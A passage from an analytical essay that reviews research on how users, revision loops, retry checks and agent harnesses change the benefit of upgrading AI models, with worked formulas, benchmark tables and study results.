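where θ is the capacity of the AI model, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into prompting. Effort costs k per unit, so the user chooses the x that makes quality − kx as large as possible. At that point, one more unit of effort adds exactly as much quality as it costs:

θs · exp(−θsx) = k

Solving for x gives the best amount of effort:

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

As the AI model improves, the user's effort x* rises only while θs/k is below e, or about 2.72. Above that value, a better model leads the user to put in less effort, so the paper's statement that x* rises as the model improves is not always true. The table shows the same upgrade, from θ = 0.3 to θ = 0.5, for a user with skill s = 1 at two costs of effort.

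| | Costly effort (k = 0.2) | Cheap effort (k = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| θs/k | 1.5, rising to 2.5 | 30, rising to 50 |
| Best effort | 1.35, rising to 1.83 | 11.34, falling to 7.82 |
| Quality with the old model | 0.333 | 0.967 |
| Quality with the new model and old effort | 0.491 | 0.997 |
| Quality with the new model and new best effort | 0.600 | 0.980 |
| Model effect | +0.158 | +0.030 |
| Prompting effect | +0.109 | −0.017 |

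A user who finds effort burdensome settles for a poor result with the old model, and the upgrade makes extra work worthwhile. A user who finds effort easy already gets nearly perfect results, so after the upgrade they work less and accept slightly lower quality than their old effort would have produced with the new model. The dividing line of e corresponds to a quality of about 63%, so under the formula a small upgrade increases effort only for people whose results were below that level.

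This undermines the paper's theoretical argument, because Jahani and colleagues justify one of their assumptions by saying that k, the cost of effort, is almost zero. When k is very small, θs/k is large and the prompting effect is negative. They also derive a prediction that the prompting effect will be larger for more skilled users. For small upgrades, this holds only when θs/k is above e² (about 7.4), where the effect is negative, so "larger" can only mean less negative.

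The experimental results do not rely on the formula, so they still hold. Participants wrote longer prompts for the better model, and those prompts worked better on it. The formula doesn't explain why, possibly because it treats prompting as an amount of effort and cannot represent a prompt that suits one model better than another.

### Which users gained most

Weaker users gained more from the upgrade. Jahani and colleagues ranked people's scores within each group and tested whether the gain changed with rank. In their fitted line, the total gain falls from about 0.022 for the lowest scores to 0.011 for the highest. The model effect alone also falls, from about 0.011 to 0.005.

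The prompting effect showed no statistically significant difference by skill. This is not good evidence that everyone adapted equally well, because the effect's estimated decline with rank was almost as steep as the model effect's, and its margin of error was about twice as wide.

The researchers measured skill only by how well someone's images scored. The pattern also depends partly on how they measured similarity. With DreamSim, which is designed to match human judgments more closely, one analysis suggested that the upgrade helped the best performers more.

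### When people get less from a chatbot than it can do alone

In the image experiment, a person always wrote the prompt. With language models, researchers can also give the whole task directly to the model and see whether a human user improves the result.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems as if they were the patient. They then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose a course of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

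Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user began with only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those the user added more symptoms later. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition about two thirds to three quarters of the time, but many participants did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and left the user to choose. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar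 words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The gap in naming conditions may be partly due to scoring. A response counted as correct if it included one correct condition, regardless of how many wrong ones it listed, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to be right. The choice of action does not have this problem because there was only one answer.

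The difference between the models on that question also disappeared when real people used them. Alone, GPT-4o chose the right action in 64.7% of cases and Llama 3 in 48.8%, but people using either model did not perform detectably differently from the control group. Someone who chose GPT-4o for its higher solo score would have expected a benefit that these users did not get.

These models were from 2024, and none was a reasoning model. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models would help real users more or just widen the gap between the knowledge in a model and what people get from it. Simulating users is not a reliable way to find out. When the researchers had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

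In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Experts graded the work out of 7. On written and analytical tasks, the models' own answers improved by 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best scored above 6. People working without AI averaged 3.52.

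People using AI averaged about 4.35 for quality, whichever model they had. They improved on the weaker models' drafts, which scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but did worse than the strongest models did alone. Better models did save people time, with tasks overall finished about 8% faster for each year of model progress.

The payment scheme may explain part of this result. Participants got a bonus for a grade of 5 or more and nothing extra for a 6 or 7, so they had little reason to aim above 5. But the average grade was 4.35, which means many participants scored below 5 despite the bonus for reaching it.

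The task may also explain why people made good use of the better image model but not the better language models. It is easy to see whether a picture matches its target, but harder to recognise that a consulting report is better than the one you would have written, or that one of two suggested diagnoses is right. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar problem among people with little biology experience, who did much better with language models than without them but often worse than the models alone.

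### Skill in prompting and knowledge of the subject

Users can fail because they don't know how to prompt a model, or because they don't know the subject well enough to say what they want and judge the answer. Practice with AI may fix only the first problem.

Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Elevates AI Usage*, tested the effect of subject knowledge by giving the same image model to 50 professional artists and 49 other people with similar levels of education. In a copying task much like the one Jahani and colleagues used, the artists' images were closer to the originals. The artists also did better when asked to depart from the original as far as possible. They had used AI more, but the researchers controlled for this. GPT-4o, writing prompts from the same pictures, copied about as well as the artists, so copying at that level did not require a trained person.

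Experience with AI seems to be a poor measure of prompting skill. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, light users of generative AI tended to score higher than heavier users, and frequent programmers scored lower than others. People who used critical thinking at work did better. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to assume that regular users are experts.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to measure people's ability to solve problems alone separately from their ability to solve them with AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. People who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but the correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered more questions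 alone, which allowed a more precise estimate.

People's skill at answering the questions mattered only about half as much when they had AI help. Their ability to work with the model was a separate skill, and it helped slightly more on questions the model usually got right. Riedl and Weidmann conclude that AI substitutes for skill at the questions and complements the ability to work with the model, which they expect to become more valuable as models get stronger. They base that forecast mainly on differences between questions, not on comparisons between successive models.

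Part of this separate ability may be working out what information the model needs. Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each person's messages for signs that the writer was considering what information the AI had. People with higher ratings got better replies and did better with AI, but had no clear advantage when working alone. Because the ratings are based on the prompts, they may partly measure how clear a prompt is rather than what its writer was considering.

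Subject knowledge matters most when a wrong answer looks right. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left. When given the task in a single request, the agent tended to invent that information from other columns and then use the same columns to predict it. The program then appeared to be at least 90% accurate, but this figure did not measure how well it could predict who would actually leave.

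Eleven of the 20 participants handed in work with this fault. Participants who knew more about data science were more likely to split up the task, question the agent's assumptions and check its output, while those who knew less were more likely to let it make the important decisions. People who delegated more finished more of the task in the 30 minutes allowed, but were more likely to produce invalid work. Because there were so few participants, Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses to test.

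Goedecke describes the same advantage in his own work as a programmer. When he knows the code, he can ask a model whether the software already does something, or say that a solution should be simpler. Most people may lack that knowledge for much of what they ask. In *Speaking the Right Language*, a language model classified the user as a novice in 63.9% of 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and as an expert in 1.6%.

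There is less evidence on whether newer models help novices or experts more. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 models or no AI. Translators worked faster and better with models trained with more compute, and the gains were four times larger for less skilled translators. Riedl and Weidmann, however, found no sign that the choice between the two models they tested mattered more for people of low or high ability.

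Neither experiment replayed people's prompts on another model. The translators' result could mean that weaker users write prompts that suit better models, or that better models need less correction, which weaker users are less able to provide. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have novices and experts use both an old and a new model, then replay each group's prompts on the other model.

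## Revising answers, with and without an outside check

Software can automate the refinement that users do by hand, in a loop like this:

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A source of feedback judges the answer. This can be the same model, another model, a person, or a program such as a set of software tests.
3. A stopping rule ends the loop if the answer passes or the budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, the model receives the task, its earlier answers and the feedback, and writes a new answer. The loop then returns to step 2.
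5. A selection rule picks the answer to hand in, such as the last one, the one with the best score or the most common one.

Repeated sampling is a simpler version in which the model starts afresh each time instead of revising.

Every step after the first depends on the feedback. If the feedback can't separate right answers from wrong ones, the model will rewrite correct work, the loop will stop at the wrong moment, and the selection will be little better than chance. The source of the feedback can therefore determine whether a loop narrows or widens a new model's lead.

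### Early tests of self-correction

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote a draft, then criticised and rewrote it for up to four rounds, with the earlier drafts and criticism kept in the prompt. The feedback had to be specific, such as a suggestion to replace a slow loop that added up the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n(n+1)/2.

Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0 to 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good.

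The results are limited evidence that stronger models benefit more from revision. Averaged over the seven tasks, the gain was 13.5 points for GPT-3.5, 17.7 for ChatGPT and 25.0 for GPT-4. But four of the tasks relied mainly on judges who chose between outputs, so a large gain there shows that the judges preferred the revision, not that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had widened. In the other three tasks, most of the difference in gains between models comes from one task, writing a sentence that contains up to 30 given words.

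According to Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, that task was flawed because the feedback prompt gave the model clearer instructions than the original request did, so the revision loop was making up for a poor prompt. When they put the clearer instructions into the first request, a single answer scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%.

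Huang and colleagues also asked models to review and redo their answers to reasoning questions, first with no outside help and then with a loop that stopped as soon as the answer was correct.

| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Loop stops when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
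| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

On the common-sense questions, GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 6 points on first answers and by 38 after two unaided revisions, because GPT-3.5 kept abandoning correct answers. When the answer key was used to stop revision once an answer was correct, GPT-4 trailed by 4 points. GPT-4 answered only a sample of 200 questions, so the 6- and 4-point differences could be chance, but the 38-point lead is far too large for that. The last column is also unrealistic, because a model that can use the answer key to rule out wrong answers to a multiple-choice question can reach the right one by trying each option.

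Comparisons also need to account for the extra calls to the model. In one test by Huang and colleagues, three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers to school mathematics problems and scored 83.0%, using nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave a score of 88.2%.

### Repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

A revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

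score after revision = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

The score rises only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), a threshold that increases with the model's starting accuracy. A model that starts at 50% has to repair wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. At 95%, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the spoil rate, because the model starts with 19 right answers for every wrong one.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of change in five fairly recent models that revised their answers without outside help. One test used satisfiability puzzles, in which the model must find a combination of true and false values that meets a list of conditions. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. The other tests included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level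 questions. The table gives the repair and spoiling rates for three of the models, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the third.

| Test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability: wrong answers repaired | 74% | 58% | 100% |
| Satisfiability: right answers spoiled | 0% | 1% | 0% |
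| BBEH, multiple choice: repaired | 20% | 27% | 25% |
| BBEH, multiple choice: spoiled | 38% | 23% | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: repaired | 12% | 19% | 16% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: spoiled | 77% | 52% | 27% |

The models almost never spoiled a correct solution to a satisfiability puzzle, because they could confirm that it worked. All five improved, Flash Lite from 61% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. So a model can revise well without an outside check, but only if it can judge an answer more reliably than it can produce one. Across BBEH as a whole, problem types with easily checked answers also tended to show larger gains.

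On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3 Pro corrected about the same share of its errors as Flash Lite but changed far fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose by only about 1 point, compared with nearly 6 for Flash Lite, because it started at 84% and had few errors to correct. Revision therefore narrowed the gap between the two models, even though Gemini 3 Pro was better at revising.

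The spoiling rates for Humanity's Last Exam probably look worse than they are, because Haiku answered only 11% of those questions correctly at first, and some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses that it had no reason to keep. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with using the same amount of computing to generate several independent answers. Debate had done poorly in that comparison in 2023.

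Stronger models may also have harder mistakes to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which separates finding an error from correcting it, reports that two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Claude, corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The proposed explanation is that a weak model makes shallow mistakes it can catch on a second look, while a strong model's remaining errors come from deeper misunderstandings. This resembles METR's distinction between spurious and real failures. Gemini Pro's repair rates don't fit well, so the pattern may depend on the models and tasks.

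### Four upgrades, revised with and without feedback

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models fail to revise well because they can't find the problem or because they can't fix it. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem comes with a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer succeeds only if it meets all of them. Thirty-four models each gave a first answer and could revise it up to four times. In one condition they revised without feedback, and in the other they received feedback about the checklist items they had missed.

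Without feedback, revision barely changed scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while GPT-4o fell from 8.3% to 6.9%. Gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points. With feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was given the whole checklist but not told which items it had missed. Its main difficulty was evidently knowing what a good answer required. A carefully written prompt supplies the same kind of information as the checklist, and a user who can state the requirements could put them in the first request.

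The results for successive models from the same developer show what happens to an upgrade's lead.

| Upgrade | Lead on first answers | Lead after revision without feedback | Lead after revision with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | 15.1 points | 14.9 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Flash | 9.0 | 11.5 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 4.1 | 7.3 | −16.5 |

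Revision without feedback changed each lead by only a few points. Feedback widened two leads, narrowed one and reversed one. Sonnet 4's lead narrowed because of a ceiling effect, since both Claude models scored above 93% with feedback. Its odds of success were about twice the other model's both before and after feedback.

GPT-5's poor result is harder to explain. Its medium reasoning effort and the 10,000-token limit for reasoning models may have held it back, but the older o3-mini reached 98.2% under the same settings. GPT-4.1 may also have had an advantage because it helped write the checklists and graded every answer, including its own.

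Some models were too weak to make full use of good feedback. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 1.4% to only 30.1%, while the 70-billion version rose from 4.7% to 69.7%, widening the gap between them from about 3 percentage points to about 40. A user who gives detailed criticism would therefore gain much more from moving to the larger model than a user who takes the first answer.

Revising can also make a model's answers worse. Lee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's first revision changed little, but its second turned 19.1% of responses from correct to incorrect and only 8.1% from incorrect to correct. These figures must give credit for partly successful answers, since only about 8% of the model's answers met a full checklist. After the first turn, the model also reasoned much less, using about 70% fewer tokens, and mostly confirmed that its previous answer was consistent.

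### Trying again with a perfect check

A perfect check accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Proof checkers come close to this, because a program can confirm each step of a proof written in a formal language. With such a check, a model can keep trying until it succeeds. If it has a chance p of success on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

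Researchers call this figure coverage. The table applies the formula to two pairs of models, one pair working on fairly easy tasks and the other on very hard ones.

| Tries | Old model | New model | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 78.4% | 29.6 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 99.4% | 10.1 |
| | | | |
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 24.1 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 99.8% | 4.7 |

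On the easier tasks, allowing ten tries cuts the new model's lead from 20 points to 10. On the hard ones, allowing fifty tries increases the lead from 1 point, which is too small for most tests to detect, to 24.

In both cases, the new model's lead over the old one grows at first and then shrinks. Early on, extra tries help the new model more because each one is more likely to succeed. Later, the new model has nearly everything right and the old one catches up. If the lead is measured in points on the easier tasks, extra tries would therefore seem to complement the new model's improvement after three tries, but to substitute for it after ten.

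When gains are measured in percentage points, the formula can make extra tries either a complement to a stronger model or a substitute for one, depending on the difficulty of the tasks and the number of tries. On the other scales, the result is always the same. Extra tries remove a larger share of the stronger model's errors and multiply its odds of success by more, so they are a complement on both of those scales. They multiply the weaker model's score by more, so they are a substitute when gains are measured as a ratio of scores.

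The formula assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which makes repeated tries less useful. A model that always solves 40% of its tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 40%, but it gains nothing from extra tries. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. The formula predicts that it will solve 96% of them within ten tries, but its success rates on the individual problems imply only 61%. It almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

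Bringing in a second model may not help much either. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of this Llama model and Google's Gemma-7B on the same problems, so the two tended to struggle with the same ones. If an upgraded model can occasionally solve problems that the old one never could, it could help someone who can retry far more than its average score suggests.

### When the check accepts wrong answers

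Most checks make mistakes. Software tests miss bugs, and a language model acting as judge can find a wrong argument convincing. Suppose a check accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. The chance that a single try is both right and accepted is tp, and the chance that it is accepted at all is tp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that, if the loop hands in one of the accepted answers at random, its success rate approaches a ceiling as the number of tries grows:

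ceiling = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

Suppose the check accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. With unlimited tries, the old model from the easier tasks can reach only 71% accuracy, and the new one 87%. After ten tries, the new model leads by 18 points, compared with 10 under a perfect check. The faulty check preserves most of the new model's lead because accepting wrong answers limits how much the old model can gain from more tries.

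The same check's errors do much more harm on the hard tasks. After fifty tries, the old model succeeds 9% of the time and the new one 17%, a lead of 8 points, compared with 24 under a perfect check. Right answers are so rare on these tasks that most of the answers the check accepts are wrong. A check that is good enough for easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless for hard ones, even with the same error rates.

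The same limit appears with real software tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran the passing programs through a much larger set. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. Several models could not have matched the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempts even with unlimited tries, because those first attempts were correct more often than the weaker models' programs that had passed the basic tests.

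More tries can also make results worse if hidden bugs do harm. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of tries was then often below ten, even if computing were free. A problem that remains unsolved after several tries is probably hard, so the next program to pass the tests is more likely to have a bug they missed. When a bug did more harm than a correct program did good, it was sometimes best not to use the weaker model at all.

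Stronger models make fewer errors, but Iyengar found, on three sets of programming tasks, that their wrong answers are more likely to pass a check. The example above assumes the same false acceptance rate for both models, so it makes the new model look somewhat better than it should.

Choosing the most common answer needs no separate check, but it fails when the model usually makes the same mistake. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000, while methods for picking the right answer stopped improving at around 100. Iyengar puts the accuracy of majority voting on these problems near 43%, which means that voting failed on more than half of them.

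Adding judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In one mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar studied as judges, so a majority vote would approve them. Extra judges help only if they raise the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong answers. They did so on a science test but not on the mathematics test.

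### ARC-AGI-2 and an evolution loop on three models

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles with a built-in but imperfect check. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and the solver has to work out the rule from a few example pairs and apply it to a new grid. If the solver writes the rule as a program, the program can be tested on the example pairs, where the right output is known. Passing this test doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because many different programs fit the examples but produce different outputs for the new grid.

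In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025), the organisation behind the benchmark, verified that a refinement loop by the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. The best single model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Poetiq reported that both models scored about the same with its loop, which would mean that the loop erased Opus 4.5's lead of nearly 7 points.

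Single models overtook Poetiq's December loop within a few weeks. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), from a company that makes tools for coding agents, reports that the best model's score rose from 54.2% at the start of 2026 (GPT-5.2 Pro) to 84.6% about two and a half months later (Gemini 3 Deep Think). By July, Claude Opus 5 had a verified score of 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

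Some of that progress may come from refinement that now happens inside the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle from the earlier ARC-AGI-1 that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000. With longer reasoning, a model can try a rule, find that it fails and try another. Chollet and colleagues expected developers to build general refinement methods into their own products, so that outside loops would have an advantage mainly where they add specialised knowledge or a good check.

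Imbue then tested its own loop on three models of very different strength, which makes it one of the few direct tests of whether refinement helps better models less. The loop keeps a collection of candidate programs for each puzzle and works as follows:

1. It starts with a program that returns the grid unchanged.
2. It picks a program from the collection, favouring those with higher scores. A quarter of the time it picks three, to combine their ideas.
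3. The model sees the examples, the chosen program and a picture of the cells it got wrong. It describes the rule in words and writes a new program.
4. The loop runs the new program and scores it. Accuracy on the example pairs makes up 90% of the score. A language model's judgement of whether the rule suits the new grids counts for 7%, and the simplicity of the code for 3%.
5. It stops after finding two programs above a set score, or after 16 rounds, and submits the two best different answers. The benchmark allows two attempts.

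The last two parts of the score are meant to catch programs that fit the examples for the wrong reason. In one puzzle, every example has a red dividing line but the new grids have yellow and green ones, so a program that looks for red passes the examples but fails on the new grids.

| | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the loop | 12.1% | 34.0% | 88.1% |
| With the loop | 34.0% | 61.4% | 95.1% |
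| Gain in points | 21.9 | 27.4 | 7.0 |
| Ratio of scores | × 2.81 | × 1.81 | × 1.08 |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 42% | 59% |
| Odds of success | × 3.7 | × 3.1 | × 2.6 |
| Cost per puzzle with the loop | $2.67 | $2.42 | $8.71 |

Which model the loop helped most depends on the scale used. Gemini 3 Flash, the middle model, gained the most in points, the weakest model gained the most by ratio and by odds, and the strongest had the largest share of its errors removed. Refinement therefore looks like a substitute for a better model by ratio and odds, but a complement to one by share of errors removed. In points, the gain rises and then falls as models get stronger. Imbue attributes the small gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro to saturation near 90%, which is reasonable, but doesn't establish whether the loop would help that model more on harder puzzles.

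The leads between models are easier to interpret. With the loop, Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Kimi grew from 22 points to 27, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Flash shrank from 54 to 34. Kimi with the loop exactly matched Flash without it, so a buyer could have used refinement instead of upgrading from Kimi to Flash. Refinement could not have replaced the upgrade from Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Flash with the loop was still 27 points behind Pro without it.

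This was the company's own run on the 120 public puzzles. The organisers had paused evaluation of new submissions on private puzzles, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* treats scores on public sets as self-reported. Models may also have been trained on the public puzzles or similar ones. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Imbue says all three runs used the same framework and prompts, but its instructions for reproducing them list an earlier version of the code for the Gemini 3 Flash run.

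The strongest model's improvement also rests on few puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from roughly 14 failures to 6, and two more successes would have raised its gain in odds from a factor of 2.6 to about 4, the largest of the three models. The decline in this gain from the weakest model to the strongest is therefore weak evidence of substitution.

### A model that checks its own proofs

The mathematics Olympiad is a harder test of refinement because it requires full proofs in ordinary language, which no simple program can check. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same model to write the proofs and look for mistakes in them:

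1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour above reaching a final answer.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. A separate prompt tells the model to act only as a grader. It goes through the solution step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument, without trying to fix them.
4. The model can review this list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
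6. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the grader five times, and gives up if serious problems persist.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 contest whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. (The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests, separately had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best themselves. They scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively.

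GPT-5's lead over Grok-4 thus fell from 17 points to nothing. The contest had only six problems and all three models solved five, so it can't show whether they differ in ability, and the apparent strong substitution is uncertain. A harder contest might have shown that one model gained more than another.

The comparison also mixes several changes. MathArena's human graders scored solutions from a fixed number of attempts, while Huang and Yang reran their pipeline until they got an accepted solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always used them all on its first attempt at a problem. Step 2 alone gives it a second allowance, so part of the gain must come from letting it continue.

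A second contest gives better evidence that the pipeline works, because MathArena ran the evaluation independently. On the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have moved it from 92nd place to 3rd among the human contestants. The pipeline's code became public before the contest, so its design could not have been fitted to those problems. MathArena tested the pipeline with only one model, so we can't tell from this result whether it helps weaker models more.

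These gains are surprising because the gains in *RefineBench* were tiny, and models there also had no outside feedback. The pipeline's grader had one narrow job, explicit standards for a valid proof, and five chances to catch a mistake, whereas a *RefineBench* model had to revise its answer to meet a checklist it could not see. Finding a broken step in a proof may also be easier than finding what is missing from an essay. Huang and Yang say their grader seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

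### Using more of a budget, and using it better

A loop can also fall short because the model stops too soon. In June 2026, researchers separated this problem from poor use of feedback. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a series of optimization tasks in which it repeatedly submitted work and tried to raise its score. It had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model produce poems that a hidden judge would score highly. It could learn the judge's preferences only by requesting scores for sample poems within a fixed budget.

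The final result depends on how many scores the agent obtains before it stops and how much it improves with each one. Without intervention, agents with larger budgets used a smaller share of them. Better prompting and a new harness together roughly doubled the final results at every budget tested.

The added prompt mainly improved how the agent used each score. It told the agent that the judge's preferences were learnable and near-perfect results were possible, and advised it to keep testing different ideas. When agents could request up to 10,000 scores, those with this prompt requested fewer than those without it and ended with better results. They also used about 1.3 times as many tokens, so some of the improvement came from thinking longer about the same feedback.

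The most successful changes to the harness used handoffs or shortened the agent's history. In a handoff, when an agent submitted its work, the software ended its session and started a new agent with the saved prompt, the previous agent's summary and the earlier results. With a large budget, handoffs kept the search going longer. With a budget of 1,000, agents already used almost all of it without handoffs. Handoffs still improved the result, but used about 2.4 times as many tokens.

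Simply forcing the agent to continue worked badly. When it had to spend 95% of its budget before finishing, it requested large batches of scores for prompts it had already tried. When the software answered every submission with a request to work harder, the agent eventually declared in 13 of 15 runs that there was nothing left to gain, typically with more than half the budget unspent.

Stopping early is a spurious failure in METR's terms, and a newer model might not do it. The experiment didn't test that, because it didn't compare an older and a newer model from the same developer. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was given the sentence about high scores being possible, its result on a budget of 1,000 rose from 0.133 to 0.412, a larger improvement than Opus 4.6 showed. That sentence also gave the agents true information that an ordinary user might not have, since people with a new problem rarely know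 how good a solution can get.

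## Agent harnesses and what the model is allowed to remember

The handoffs that improved Claude Opus 4.6's results mostly changed what information the model received at each step. A poor harness can waste a good model's work in ways that a poorly worded question can't, because an agent may call its model hundreds of times on a long task, and each call depends on what the harness passes on from earlier ones.

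The main choices in designing a harness are:

- **Tools.** An agent with a web search tool can answer questions that the same model could not answer from memory.
- **What to keep.** The harness can send back the model's past actions and their results, its visible notes, and the private reasoning that led to each action, or only some of these.
- **What to do when memory is full.** A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When the history gets too long, the harness can drop the oldest part (truncation) or replace it with a summary (compaction).
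- **Planning and checking.** A single loop can do everything, or the harness can make separate calls to the model as a planner, a worker and a reviewer.

A stronger model might depend less on these choices, for instance because it takes better notes, or it might gain more from a good harness because it has more worth remembering.

### Games with no instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts heavy demands on memory. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an agent has to explore unfamiliar games, infer the goal, learn how the game works and plan its moves, without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the median first-time player who finished it.

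There are 25 public games, which anyone can play, and a "semi-private" set for official scores. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games, but it has to send them to the developers' servers when it tests commercial models. Scores on the two sets are not interchangeable. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, but some models have scored higher on the public games.

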